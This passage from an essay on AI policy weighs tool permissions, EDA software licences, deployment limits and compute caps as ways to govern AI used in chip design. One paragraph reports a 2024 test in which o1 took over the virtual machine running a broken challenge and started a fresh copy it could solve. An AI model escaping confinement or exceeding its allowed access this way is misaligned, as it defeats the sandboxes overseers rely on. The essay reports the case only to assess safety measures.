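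Limits on tools and permissions restrict what a model can access without changing the model itself. Chip companies already impose them for their own reasons. NVIDIA's Codex agents can read production systems but not change them. Li and colleagues' layout agent received only selected figures from the commercial tools and still finished most of its designs. Useful chip design is therefore possible under fairly tight restrictions.

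The restrictions are only as good as the software that enforces them. Tcl's `exec` command can start any other program on the machine, so permission to write Tcl can amount to permission to do almost anything. A company can block that command or run the scripts on an isolated computer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was given a broken challenge. The model gained control of the virtual machine that was supposed to run the challenge and started a new copy that it could solve. It got past one layer of its confinement without being told to, though it did not leave the server.

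### Control through EDA licences

A government could also act quickly through the companies that own the engines, since nobody can finish an advanced chip without those engines. In late May 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens by letter that they needed a government licence to sell EDA software to China. It dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade agreement.

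The episode shows that letters to three companies can interrupt a whole country's supply of the main commercial tools within days. It lasted less than six weeks, so it provides little evidence about long-term effects. Chinese firms could probably keep using installed software until their licences ran out, though without the usual updates and support. A longer ban would have given them more reason to buy from Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean, or to develop open programs like OpenROAD. General models that can write EDA software would make such substitutes easier to build.

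The restriction also depended on the customer's country, which a vendor can check. A safety rule would have to depend on the kind of AI the customer uses, which a vendor can't easily check because the command `compile_ultra` looks the same in its records whether an engineer or an agent typed it. Very heavy use might suggest an agent, but a narrow optimiser such as DSO.ai also runs the tools many times.

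Licences would work better against the developers of general models. OpenAI needs Synopsys's permission to train a model on its tools, so a government could forbid such agreements or attach conditions to them. This would slow the growth of one skill without affecting the rest of the model. It would also bring the government into conflict with the vendors, since Synopsys expects to earn money from GPT-Synopsys. The way the 2025 restriction ended suggests that a government that uses EDA software as a bargaining tool may give up a safety rule for an unrelated concession.

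### Limits on use instead of training

A defender of the narrow approach can accept most of this and reply that narrowness was only a means to safety. If a general model works inside a locked-down system and can access only one design, and engineers and exact software check the circuits it produces, its unrelated abilities may not matter. Drexler's position is close to this, and Aguirre's Tool AI allows for it. A rule could then apply to deployment, not training. For example, a developer could train a general model but offer chip companies only a restricted chip-design service.

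This is the most workable version of the proposal. An inspector can examine permissions and logs more easily than the contents of a model's weights. Companies would lose little, because they could still use the best models available. It suits the rewriting of existing circuits particularly well, since equivalence checking works the same way however capable the model is.

Restricting a general model to chip design when it is deployed protects against some dangers much better than others. A restricted service would stop a customer from using a chip-design agent to plan a cyberattack. It would do nothing about a model that behaved dangerously during training or in its developer's own laboratory, and thieves could steal the unrestricted version. The developer would also have spent heavily on a model that could do many other jobs, and would want to sell it for those too. Limits on deployment may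 be enough for people who worry mainly about misuse. Aguirre and Miotti worry mainly about losing control of very capable systems, so both also want limits on what developers may train.

Accepting the reply also changes what "narrow" means. The chip company would be using general AI under supervision, and the argument for its safety would depend on how good that supervision is.

### Would narrow chip design have been safe?

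A narrow system can contribute to general AI without having any general ability itself. PrefixRL, NVCell and AlphaChip could not deceive anyone or escape from a computer, but the circuits they designed went into Hopper processors and Google's TPUs, which companies used to train general models. Relying on these systems would therefore have contributed to general AI even if general models had never learned to write Verilog.

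In 2019, Drexler argued that the most direct path to very rapid AI progress is to automate research and development, which specialised tools could do without any general agent. He also warned that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. Chip design is one of the steps that specialised tools could speed up. When OpenAI announced Jalapeño, it approvingly described a cycle in which more efficient computing leads to more capable models, more customers and more money for the next generation of infrastructure.

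The narrow tools have probably contributed modestly to that cycle. Better manufacturing and larger budgets have surely mattered more to the growth of AI than PrefixRL has. Still, a plan like *A Narrow Path*, which restricts general AI but not chip design, allows the cost of training general models to keep falling.

Aguirre's limit on computing faces the same difficulty. He cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years, and many more organisations could afford to break the limit. In the same study, the computing needed for a given score in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for general models, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would need only about 10<sup>25</sup> in five years. Aguirre accepts that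 governments might have to keep lowering the limit. Better chip design, whether by narrow or general systems, would make each limit harder to enforce.

The same tools could also help with enforcement. Aguirre wants AI chips to have security features that confirm the chips' location, restrict which other chips they can connect to, and shut them down when a permit expires. Engineers would have to design these circuits and verify that they withstand determined attackers. This work is largely reading specifications closely and looking for overlooked cases, so general models would probably help more than any narrow optimiser.
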